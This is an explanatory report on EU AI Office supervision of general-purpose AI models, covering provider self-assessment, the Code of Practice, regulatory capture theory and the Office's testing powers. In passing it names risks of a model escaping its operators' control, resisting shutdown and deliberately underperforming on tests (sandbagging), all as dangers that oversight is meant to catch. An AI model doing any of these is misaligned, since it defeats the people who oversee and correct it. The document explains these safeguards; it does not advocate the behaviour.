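# Provider self-assessment and industry input in EU AI Office supervision of general-purpose AI models

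## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a 2024 law on the development, sale and use of AI. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications, and the duties depend largely on what the product is for. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI train and then build into chatbots and other products. Its duties apply to the model itself, however it is later used. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

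The chapter relies on self-assessment. If a company needs to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company itself tests the model, decides whether the result is acceptable and writes the record. The AI Office reads that record and can ask for more or test the model itself, but no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. Some other AI products face a stricter requirement that does not apply to general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that certain high-risk systems need a check by a "notified body", a testing organisation that must be independent of the company whose product it examines.

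This arrangement raises the questions of how far the AI Office depends on the record that the company writes, and whose input shaped the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out what that record should contain. The questions are connected because a company that influences what it must report also influences what its regulator sees.

### Models, systemic risk and providers

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model under the Act as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can go into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before releasing them on the market.

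"Significant generality" is vague, but the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, give a rule of thumb. A model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data without people labelling each item. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, quotes this rule. Even models small enough to run on a phone now meet it.

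The stricter duties apply to a much smaller group, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a danger specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of the harm it could do to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and a model that acts autonomously and escapes its operators' control.

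A model usually enters this group because of the amount of computation used to train it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. In the spring 2025 answers, the Commission estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology changes. It can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as measured capabilities and the number of users.

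Even the classification of a model as posing systemic risk starts with the company, which knows its own training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company can contest the classification, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. Much of that evidence will presumably come from the company's own tests. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, provided that it learns enough about the model from another source.

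The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The company can be headquartered anywhere, so American companies that do this are providers too. A company that only builds its model into its own chatbot generally still counts. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version, in which case the basic duties should cover only the modification.

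All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models without systemic risk have to give the AI Office their technical documentation only when it asks.

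### The AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. An order or a fine against a model provider therefore legally comes from the Commission, which also proposes EU legislation and runs much of the EU's industrial policy.

The Commission created the Office by a decision of January 2024. It did so by restructuring an existing department of its digital directorate, DG CNECT, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that May. In the founding decision (European Commission, 2024), the Commission gave the Office the job of promoting innovation as well as supervising, and told it to work with stakeholders, "in particular experts from the scientific community and AI developers". Because the Office was meant from the start to have contact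 with the companies it supervises, a meeting with a provider is, on its own, very weak evidence of undue influence.

The AI Office's organisation chart reflects both jobs. The European Commission's page *European AI Office*, from May 2026, lists more than 125 staff in six units. One unit handles regulation and compliance and another handles AI safety. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, health and life science, and "AI for societal good". The total also includes administrative assistants, so it doesn't show how many people examine models. In *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that the safety unit was getting a head after the post had been vacant since June 2024, and that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser.

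Three outside bodies assist the AI Office. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. An advisory forum brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

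### The Code of Practice, and another code with a similar name

The duties in the Act are short and general. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk, for example, could mean an afternoon of testing or a year of it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) supplies the detail. The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. They drew on input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations.

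The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter, which matters most for self-assessment, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs up to this chapter writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it accepts. It then writes a Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office how it assessed a particular model and why it considers the risks acceptable.

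Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by some other adequate means. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. But the AI Office may take adherence to the Code into account when it monitors compliance, and the Commission may count commitments under the Code in a company's favour when it sets a fine. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board have both judged the Code adequate.

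The voluntary Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content is separate from the Code for general-purpose models, though the two are easily confused. It covers labelling, such as telling people that an image is a deepfake or putting machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, and signing it does not commit a company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities. It rests on Article 50 of the Act, while the general-purpose Code rests on Article 56. The Commission released a first list of the transparency code's signatories as enforcement began in August 2026, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* put the number at over 180. The Commission's list for the general-purpose Code has a little over twenty names.

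### How the rules came into force

The main dates are these.

- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties still to come.
- 30 September 2024: Drafting of the Code begins. A Commission notice that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted describes a plan of four drafting rounds, to finish in April 2025. The first draft appears on 14 November.
- 2 May 2025: The Act's own deadline for the Code passes without a final text.
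- 10 July 2025: The Code comes out, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before providers need it.
- 2 August 2025: The duties of model providers start to apply.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes a set of amendments to the Act, the AI Omnibus.
- 27 July 2026: The Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission can start to enforce the duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers: demanding information, getting access to models for evaluation, ordering corrective measures, and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
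- Late August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, has 24 August.
- 2027: Enforcement reaches models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

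For a year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) pointed out that the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2026. The gap comes from the Act's schedule, set out in Article 113 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). That article lists the parts of the Act that took effect early, in August 2025, including the chapter with the providers' duties. It excludes the article on fines for model providers and doesn't list the chapter with the investigative powers, so both had to wait for the Act's general start date a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office could talk to companies but could not compel them to answer.

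### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to August 2028. It left the schedule for providers of general-purpose models unchanged, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had observed during the negotiations that the proposed delay did not directly affect the powers over these models.

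The AI Office now has sole charge of many AI systems as well as models. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, as OpenAI does with its chatbot, the Office supervises the system too. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from banks and police forces. The Office also took over supervision of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the new responsibilities to 2 August 2026, the same day as the enforcement powers over models.

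The AI Office also gained new powers over these systems. It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep documents. It can also appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. These powers would help a regulator check a provider's account of its own model, but the Omnibus grants the inspection powers for supervising systems and leaves the separate powers over models unchanged. Where the same company provides a chatbot and its underlying model, inspecting the chatbot could well produce information about the model. The text allows the Office to use what it collects for the purposes of the Act as a whole, though the extent of this permission is untested. The Office can enter premises only within the EU, and the leading companies do much of their research elsewhere.

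The Omnibus also changed the status of codes of practice. Under the original Act, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amended Act drops that option, on the reasoning that such codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. The Commission continues to assess whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate.

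The amended Act is less definite about money and staff. It now states that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Neither gives a sum or a headcount, and both leave the amount to the ordinary EU budget procedure.

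## What theories of regulation predict when firms supply the evidence

Much of the relevant theory comes from studies of coal mines, airlines and drug laboratories, which supplied regulators with evidence about their own safety long before AI companies did. Some of it supports the practice, because a company's own inspectors can know its products better than a government inspector does, visit more often and get franker answers. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of an American drug company's Australian subsidiary. Twice a year, headquarters sent a team of usually three inspectors, who arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

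Insiders can also run checks that an official can't. One quality manager guarded against dishonesty in his own laboratory by slipping understrength samples in among the drugs it was testing, to see whether his staff would report the weak result or just write down 100 percent. AI providers have a comparable advantage because they hold the training data and earlier versions of a model, and their staff have usually worked with the model for months before anyone outside can test it.

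A regulator that writes one rule for a whole industry must either keep it vague or make it detailed in ways that suit some companies badly. Ayres and Braithwaite's example of a vague rule is the requirement that company accounts be "true and fair", which is hard to enforce because a company can usually find an eminent accountant to defend its accounts. The AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk has much the same weakness. Detailed rules become outdated because they tend to prescribe the techniques in use when they were written, and for AI models this may take only a year or two.

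### Companies that write their own rules

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a way to keep these advantages without simply trusting companies, and he and Ayres developed it further ten years later. Under his proposal, each company writes rules for its own circumstances. Outside groups can comment on the rules before a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company polices itself through an internal compliance group. If management overrules that group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. The state can punish a company for breaking its own approved rules just as it can for breaking public ones.

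American coal mine regulation worked partly this way. A mining company could submit its own plan for supporting a mine's roof, and the plan became binding once the government approved it. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced a Vanhoose Coal Company official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan.

The EU arrangement resembles this only in part. A signatory of the Code writes its own safety framework but can release a model without official approval. The American rules on oil spills, which Ayres and Braithwaite also describe, may be a closer precedent. Companies wrote prevention plans under official guidelines and a professional engineer certified them, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill.

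The Code itself is a shared text for many companies, so it is closer to what Braun and Harasimiuk call co-regulation, in which public authorities and private actors develop rules together. The appeal is again the companies' expertise, but Braun and Harasimiuk question how efficient and enforceable the result is.

Enforced self-regulation also needs a regulator that can escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to begin with persuasion and keep progressively harsher measures in reserve. The harsher the last resort, they argue, the less often a regulator will have to use it. They base part of their reasoning on a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory decides whether to comply in good faith or evade, and an agency decides whether to be flexible or insist on every rule. The payoffs are the sulphur removed each year and the factory's annual cost.

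| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The factory saves $1 million by evading whether the agency is strict or flexible, and the agency gets another 25 tons by being strict whether or not the factory evades. If they meet only once, the result is 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than cooperation. If they expect to keep meeting, the agency can do better by being flexible until the factory evades, punishing it, and returning to flexibility once it complies again.

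This strategy works only if the agency finds out about the evasion. An agency can measure the sulphur coming out of a chimney, but if its main evidence about an AI model is a report by the developer, it may stay flexible long after the developer has stopped cooperating.

### What the regulator can't see

Economists call this problem information asymmetry, in which one side knows something important that the other can't easily find out. It arises from the same expertise that makes self-regulation attractive. Braithwaite acknowledged in 1982 that companies may be more capable than government of regulating themselves but are "not necessarily more willing". An American drug executive told him that staff had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked and to volunteer nothing. Ayres and Braithwaite add that drug companies kept two kinds of records, one to establish internally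 who was at fault and another to obscure it from outsiders.

An invented example shows how much this matters for fines. Suppose that a provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and that the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million. Shortly before a release, the provider discovers a dangerous flaw in its model. Hiding the flaw would save €50 million in repairs and delay. A company that cares only about money will compare this saving with the expected fine, which is the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the fine. Hiding the flaw stops being worthwhile when

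*p* × 600 > 50, so *p* > 50/600, or about 8.3 percent.

That looks like an easy target for a regulator, and it might be if the chance of detection were outside the company's control. But suppose that the AI Office relies mainly on documents from the provider. If the documents contain some trace of the flaw, the Office has a 50 percent chance of noticing it. If they don't, it has a 2 percent chance of learning about the flaw some other way, perhaps from an employee or an outside researcher. With *r* as the chance that a trace gets into the documents, the overall chance of detection is

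*p* = 0.50*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*).

When *r* is 25 percent, *p* is 14 percent and the expected fine is €84 million, so the provider is better off being honest. If the provider can get *r* down to 5 percent by choosing carefully which tests to run and what to write down, *p* falls to 4.4 percent and the expected fine to about €26 million. Hiding the flaw then becomes the better choice financially, even though the law and the maximum fine are the same.

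To deter this provider without better detection, the fine would have to exceed €1.1 billion, nearly twice the maximum. Better outside detection would be more effective. If the Office's chance of finding an undocumented flaw rose from 2 to 10 percent, the expected fine would be €72 million even with the carefully edited documents. A regulator can deter this company without finding most hidden flaws, but it needs a way of finding them that the company can't block.

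The example is highly simplified. The €600 million is a maximum, and if the company expected a fine of only €100 million, the chance of detection would need to be 50 percent. If exposure would also cost it €400 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the threshold would drop from 8.3 to 5 percent. Employees may also refuse to take part in concealment. A fine for concealment does nothing about a flaw the company never found, and a large one could even discourage a company from looking, if it thought having a bad test result was more dangerous than having none.

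Stricter rules can make the problem worse. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that when a standard gets tougher, the companies that comply perform better but more companies risk the penalty. In the example, if dealing honestly with the flaw cost €100 million instead of €50 million, the Office would need a detection chance of almost 17 percent.

A regulator also cannot solve the problem just by demanding more documents. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality units. Industry objected that the units would stop being frank if inspectors could read their findings, and the agency agreed not to ask for the findings routinely. Model Reports could be guarded for the same reason, since companies write them for their supervisor. As a compromise, Braithwaite proposed keeping internal reports confidential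 unless management rejected the unit's advice on a violation, and retaining some direct government inspection as a check on the unit.

### Capture, and what would prove it

In the deterrence example, the regulator wants to enforce the rules but lacks the information. Theories of capture deal with a regulator, or a set of rules, that has come to serve the industry. The usual explanation, as set out in *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, is that an industry has much more at stake in a regulatory decision than members of the public do, so it invests more in influencing the decision, while the public struggles to organise. The industry's expertise adds to its advantage, because officials may need its help to understand what they are deciding.

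Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the conditions under which a regulator and a company learn to cooperate, such as repeated dealings between the same people, are also the conditions for capture and corruption. The AI Office supervises a small number of leading providers and will deal with them repeatedly, so it could develop cooperative relationships with them but is also exposed to capture and corruption.

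Their remedy is "tripartism", which gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. The EU's scientific panel, which can only advise and warn, is a much weaker check. Outsiders also need independent information to check the companies' account against. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* lists access to such information as one of three conditions for the public to be able to challenge how AI is governed.

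Many people use "capture" for any rule that an industry likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, are much stricter. On their definition, an industry must deliberately act to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, and the turn must be consistent or repeated. To establish capture, a researcher has to

- give an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong,
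- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A benefit to the industry isn't enough to show capture, since a good rule can benefit companies too. A motive isn't enough either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new railroad commission, because it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

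The first requirement is the hardest to establish for the Code. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statute as a measure of the public interest, which here would mean the Act's aim that providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The first draft of the Code would be a poor measure because the drafters could have gone beyond what the Act allows, in which case a later cut might be a correction, or companies could have influenced the draft before it was published.

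Suppose one draft of the Code required an outside test for a certain danger, providers asked the chairs to remove the requirement, and the final text left it out. This would suggest capture, but it would count towards a finding of capture only if the removal made the Code worse at achieving the Act's aim and the providers' request was a likely cause. The case would be much weaker if governments had asked for the same cut or the chairs had found that no reliable test existed. Even a well-proved instance would be one concession, and the definition of capture requires a pattern. That pattern could also appear later, in how the AI Office applies the Code.

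Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real capture, because companies don't always leave a record of what they intended. It is especially hard to meet for "cultural capture", in which officials gradually adopt an industry's assumptions and may not notice. Carpenter and Moss still apply the same test because they think people diagnose capture far too often.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Older theories concentrated on established companies that used regulation to keep out competitors. The more obvious concern with the Code is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where companies make rules or enforcement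 less demanding. The Code could still be worth having if this capture were weak.

### Oleart and Flores Moleón on the Act and the Code

In the peer-reviewed study *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (August 2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón make the broader charge that large technology companies are both subject to EU regulation and "co-producers" of it. "Technosolutionism" is the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones. They compared the AI Act, the Code and the 2019 ethics guidelines from a Commission-appointed expert group, looking for the vision of the future behind each text. They read the texts closely and coded passages on eight dimensions, including the risks each text identifies and the actors it makes responsible.

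Oleart and Flores Moleón find the sharpest contrast between the guidelines and the Code. The guidelines spread responsibility across developers, executives, regulators and citizens, and warn that no code can replace ethical reasoning. Under the Code, signatories design the safety measures, monitor the risks and report on them, with oversight from the AI Office. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that this makes trust in a model depend on whether someone has documented it properly, and leaves out political questions such as who benefits from AI and who does the work behind it. They also draw on research by Kausche and Weiss, who argue that companies with better information than their regulator can end up leading the regulation.

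Oleart and Flores Moleón describe persuasively who does what, but they offer weaker evidence of how the division of work came about. They did not conduct interviews, compare drafts of the Code or examine enforcement decisions. Their evidence of lobbying comes from earlier research on the technology sector and doesn't connect a company's request to a particular provision. Officials convinced by Ayres and Braithwaite could have written a similar text without any lobbying.

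The three documents are also not equivalent, as Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge. One would expect a compliance manual to be more technical than a statement of ethical principles, whoever wrote it. Oleart and Flores Moleón find the 2019 guidelines the least oriented towards industry, yet the expert group behind them included people from industry, and critics accused it of "ethics washing". A document's tone is therefore an unreliable guide to who influenced it.

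CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* fairly points out that the study offers an interpretation and doesn't find that companies have displaced the regulator. The related article *Shared responsibility, unequal power* (Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) maps how four EU digital laws, including the AI Act, distribute powers and responsibilities. It came out two months earlier, so it isn't a reply.

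A supporter of enforced self-regulation and a critic worried about capture could agree on what the Code says and still disagree about whether it works. To settle that, they would need to know whether companies record unwelcome results, whether the AI Office can find flaws they omit, and whether it punishes the companies it catches. To judge the companies' influence, they would need to compare the drafts with the companies' requests. In the invented example, a 2 percent chance of finding an undocumented flaw was too low and 10 percent was enough. Theories of regulation can't establish which figure is closer to the AI Office's actual chance of finding one.

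## What the AI Act and the Code leave providers to assess themselves

The provider in the invented example could hide a flaw because it chose which tests to run and what to write down. A real provider's freedom to make those choices depends on the wording of the Act and the Code, and on what the AI Office can do when it doubts what the provider reports.

### Records under Article 53, tests under Article 55

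Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider's technical documentation has to cover how it trained and tested its model and what the test results were. The AI Office and national authorities can request it. The provider also writes separate documents for companies that build the model into their own products, explaining what it can and can't do. Trade secrets can limit what goes into these documents, but not what the provider must give the AI Office, which has to keep it confidential. The only document the provider has to publish under Article 53 is a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

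These are mostly duties to keep records. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to act, including testing, incident reporting and security. The provider does all of this work itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website about the Act, summarises the Article 55 duties in its overview of the enforcement rules.

The European Commission links the Code's Safety and Security chapter to Article 55 and the other two chapters to Article 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the full text and a statement from the three chairs and six vice-chairs who wrote the chapter. They said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

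### From the safety framework to the decision to release

The first document a signatory writes is its safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires the framework to describe the company's general approach to risk, when it will run quick tests during development, and what safeguards it will need at each level of risk. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

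The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company "confirming" it, meaning it has passed the company's internal approvals. At least once a year after release, the company reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any instances in which it didn't. The Code requires the company to send the Office the framework and its updates but doesn't list this review among the documents to send, so the Office would probably have to ask for it.

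Next, the company decides which risks to examine. Four are compulsory:

- helping someone carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cause an accident with such materials,
- humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model,
- enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, and
- manipulating the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people.

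The company also has to list other possible risks, for instance to fundamental rights or public health, and work out which of them are systemic. If it concludes that a risk to public mental health isn't systemic, the later steps don't apply to that risk, though the company has to describe in the Model Report how it identified risks.

For each risk that remains, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

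The company then decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or someone gets around its safeguards. The Code does not define these tiers. A company could place its top biological tier at helping a novice produce a known toxin or at designing a new pathogen without expert help, and would have to justify either choice.

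If the model is too risky by the company's own criteria, the company has to add safeguards, hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, and assess it again. The company will find its limit harder to ignore because it wrote it down in advance. It can still raise a tier later, even after a worrying result, but it has to record the change and the reasons in a changelog that goes to the AI Office.

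For many safeguards, the Code requires only an "appropriate" measure, which can rest on either best practice or the state of the art. The glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best available way to deal with systemic risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The providers' shared practices therefore help set the standard by which the AI Office judges each of them on these safeguards.

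Tests before release have to meet a higher standard, which is at least the state of the art. Another team should be able to reproduce the results. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging. They also need enough time and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks.

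The Code has no equivalent of Braithwaite's compliance director, who must tell the regulator when overruled. A large company can meet its organisational duties partly by having an executive from outside research and product development monitor risk management, but this executive reports only within the company. Under the Code, though, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

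### When an outsider has to test the model

The main exception to self-testing is in Appendix 3.5, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two conditions holds:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer".** For the risk in question, the company can show that the model is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model.
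- **The company can't find an evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Small companies get no separate exemption from external testing, although they can ask the AI Office for help.

A model counts as similarly safe or safer only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it is more dangerous. A company releasing its most capable model yet would struggle to meet these criteria honestly, so the exception probably covers mainly smaller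 models and minor updates.

The reference model is a weaker point. It can be one that has been through the Code's full process and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. It can also be any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have faced an external test. It's also unclear whether a company could release a slightly better model under the exception, use that one as the reference for the next, and repeat this with each release. A newer reference model must have completed the full process, but one that skipped parts of it under the exception might arguably qualify.

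The exception for a company that can't find an evaluator depends on the company's own judgement of who is qualified. The Code requires expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, proper information security and, if the evaluator needs confidential information, an agreement to protect it. These criteria are sensible, but for a risk such as biological weapons only a few organisations may meet them, and they may all be busy. The company doesn't need the AI Office's permission to go ahead without an evaluator. It explains in the Model Report how it met the conditions for the exception.

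An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The definition doesn't mention fees. A single paid contract probably wouldn't make an evaluator dependent, but earning most of its income from one AI company probably would. The company chooses the evaluator and has to explain its choice in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least notice if a company always picks the same friendly evaluator.

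The rule applies to the full assessment, which a company carries out before release and repeats for certain later updates. The company does not need an outsider for the quick tests it runs during development.

After release, the company has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and any available record of the model's reasoning. The only exception is for similarly safe or safer models. The company also selects these evaluators, using criteria it must publish, but they don't have to accept. The company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

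### Model Reports and incident reports

According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the company must justify the release in its Model Report and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also describe every safeguard and its limits, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

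The company gives the AI Office the report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the justification for release and describes any major changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results and the external reports. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

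The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

Incident reports have stricter deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
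|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was the cause. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. Near misses have no separate deadline. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

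Incidents are also harder to hide than bad test results, which may leave no trace outside the company. A power cut or a death leaves evidence with the police, hospitals and journalists, so the AI Office could hear about it from someone other than the provider.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents providers must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must give its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is misleading. The power is broad, but officials have to know what to ask for. If a provider never ran a certain test, the Commission can find that out through a request, but not what the result would have been.

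To find that out, the AI Office would need to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits this in two situations, in both cases after the Office has consulted the AI Board:

- to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

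An investigation of systemic risk doesn't have to begin with an information request, and the words "in particular" suggest that it doesn't need an alert either. Issuing an alert takes a simple majority of the panel's members. It speeds up the process because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can also ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider.

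The Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface through which software sends questions to it, or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can extend to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the machines it runs on, and can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the testers do, because the company could otherwise see the test questions and prepare its next model for them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

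Outside experts can run these tests for the Commission. Members of the scientific panel are an obvious choice, since the Commission wants them to be independent of any AI provider. When it appoints an expert, the Commission has to consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The Code's definition of independence has no equivalent check. The Commission could therefore question the independence of an evaluator in the autumn if a company had hired it as an independent tester in the spring. The check makes the Commission's tests more credible but shrinks an already small pool of experts.

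If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative by providers based outside the EU. It can request that a provider reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

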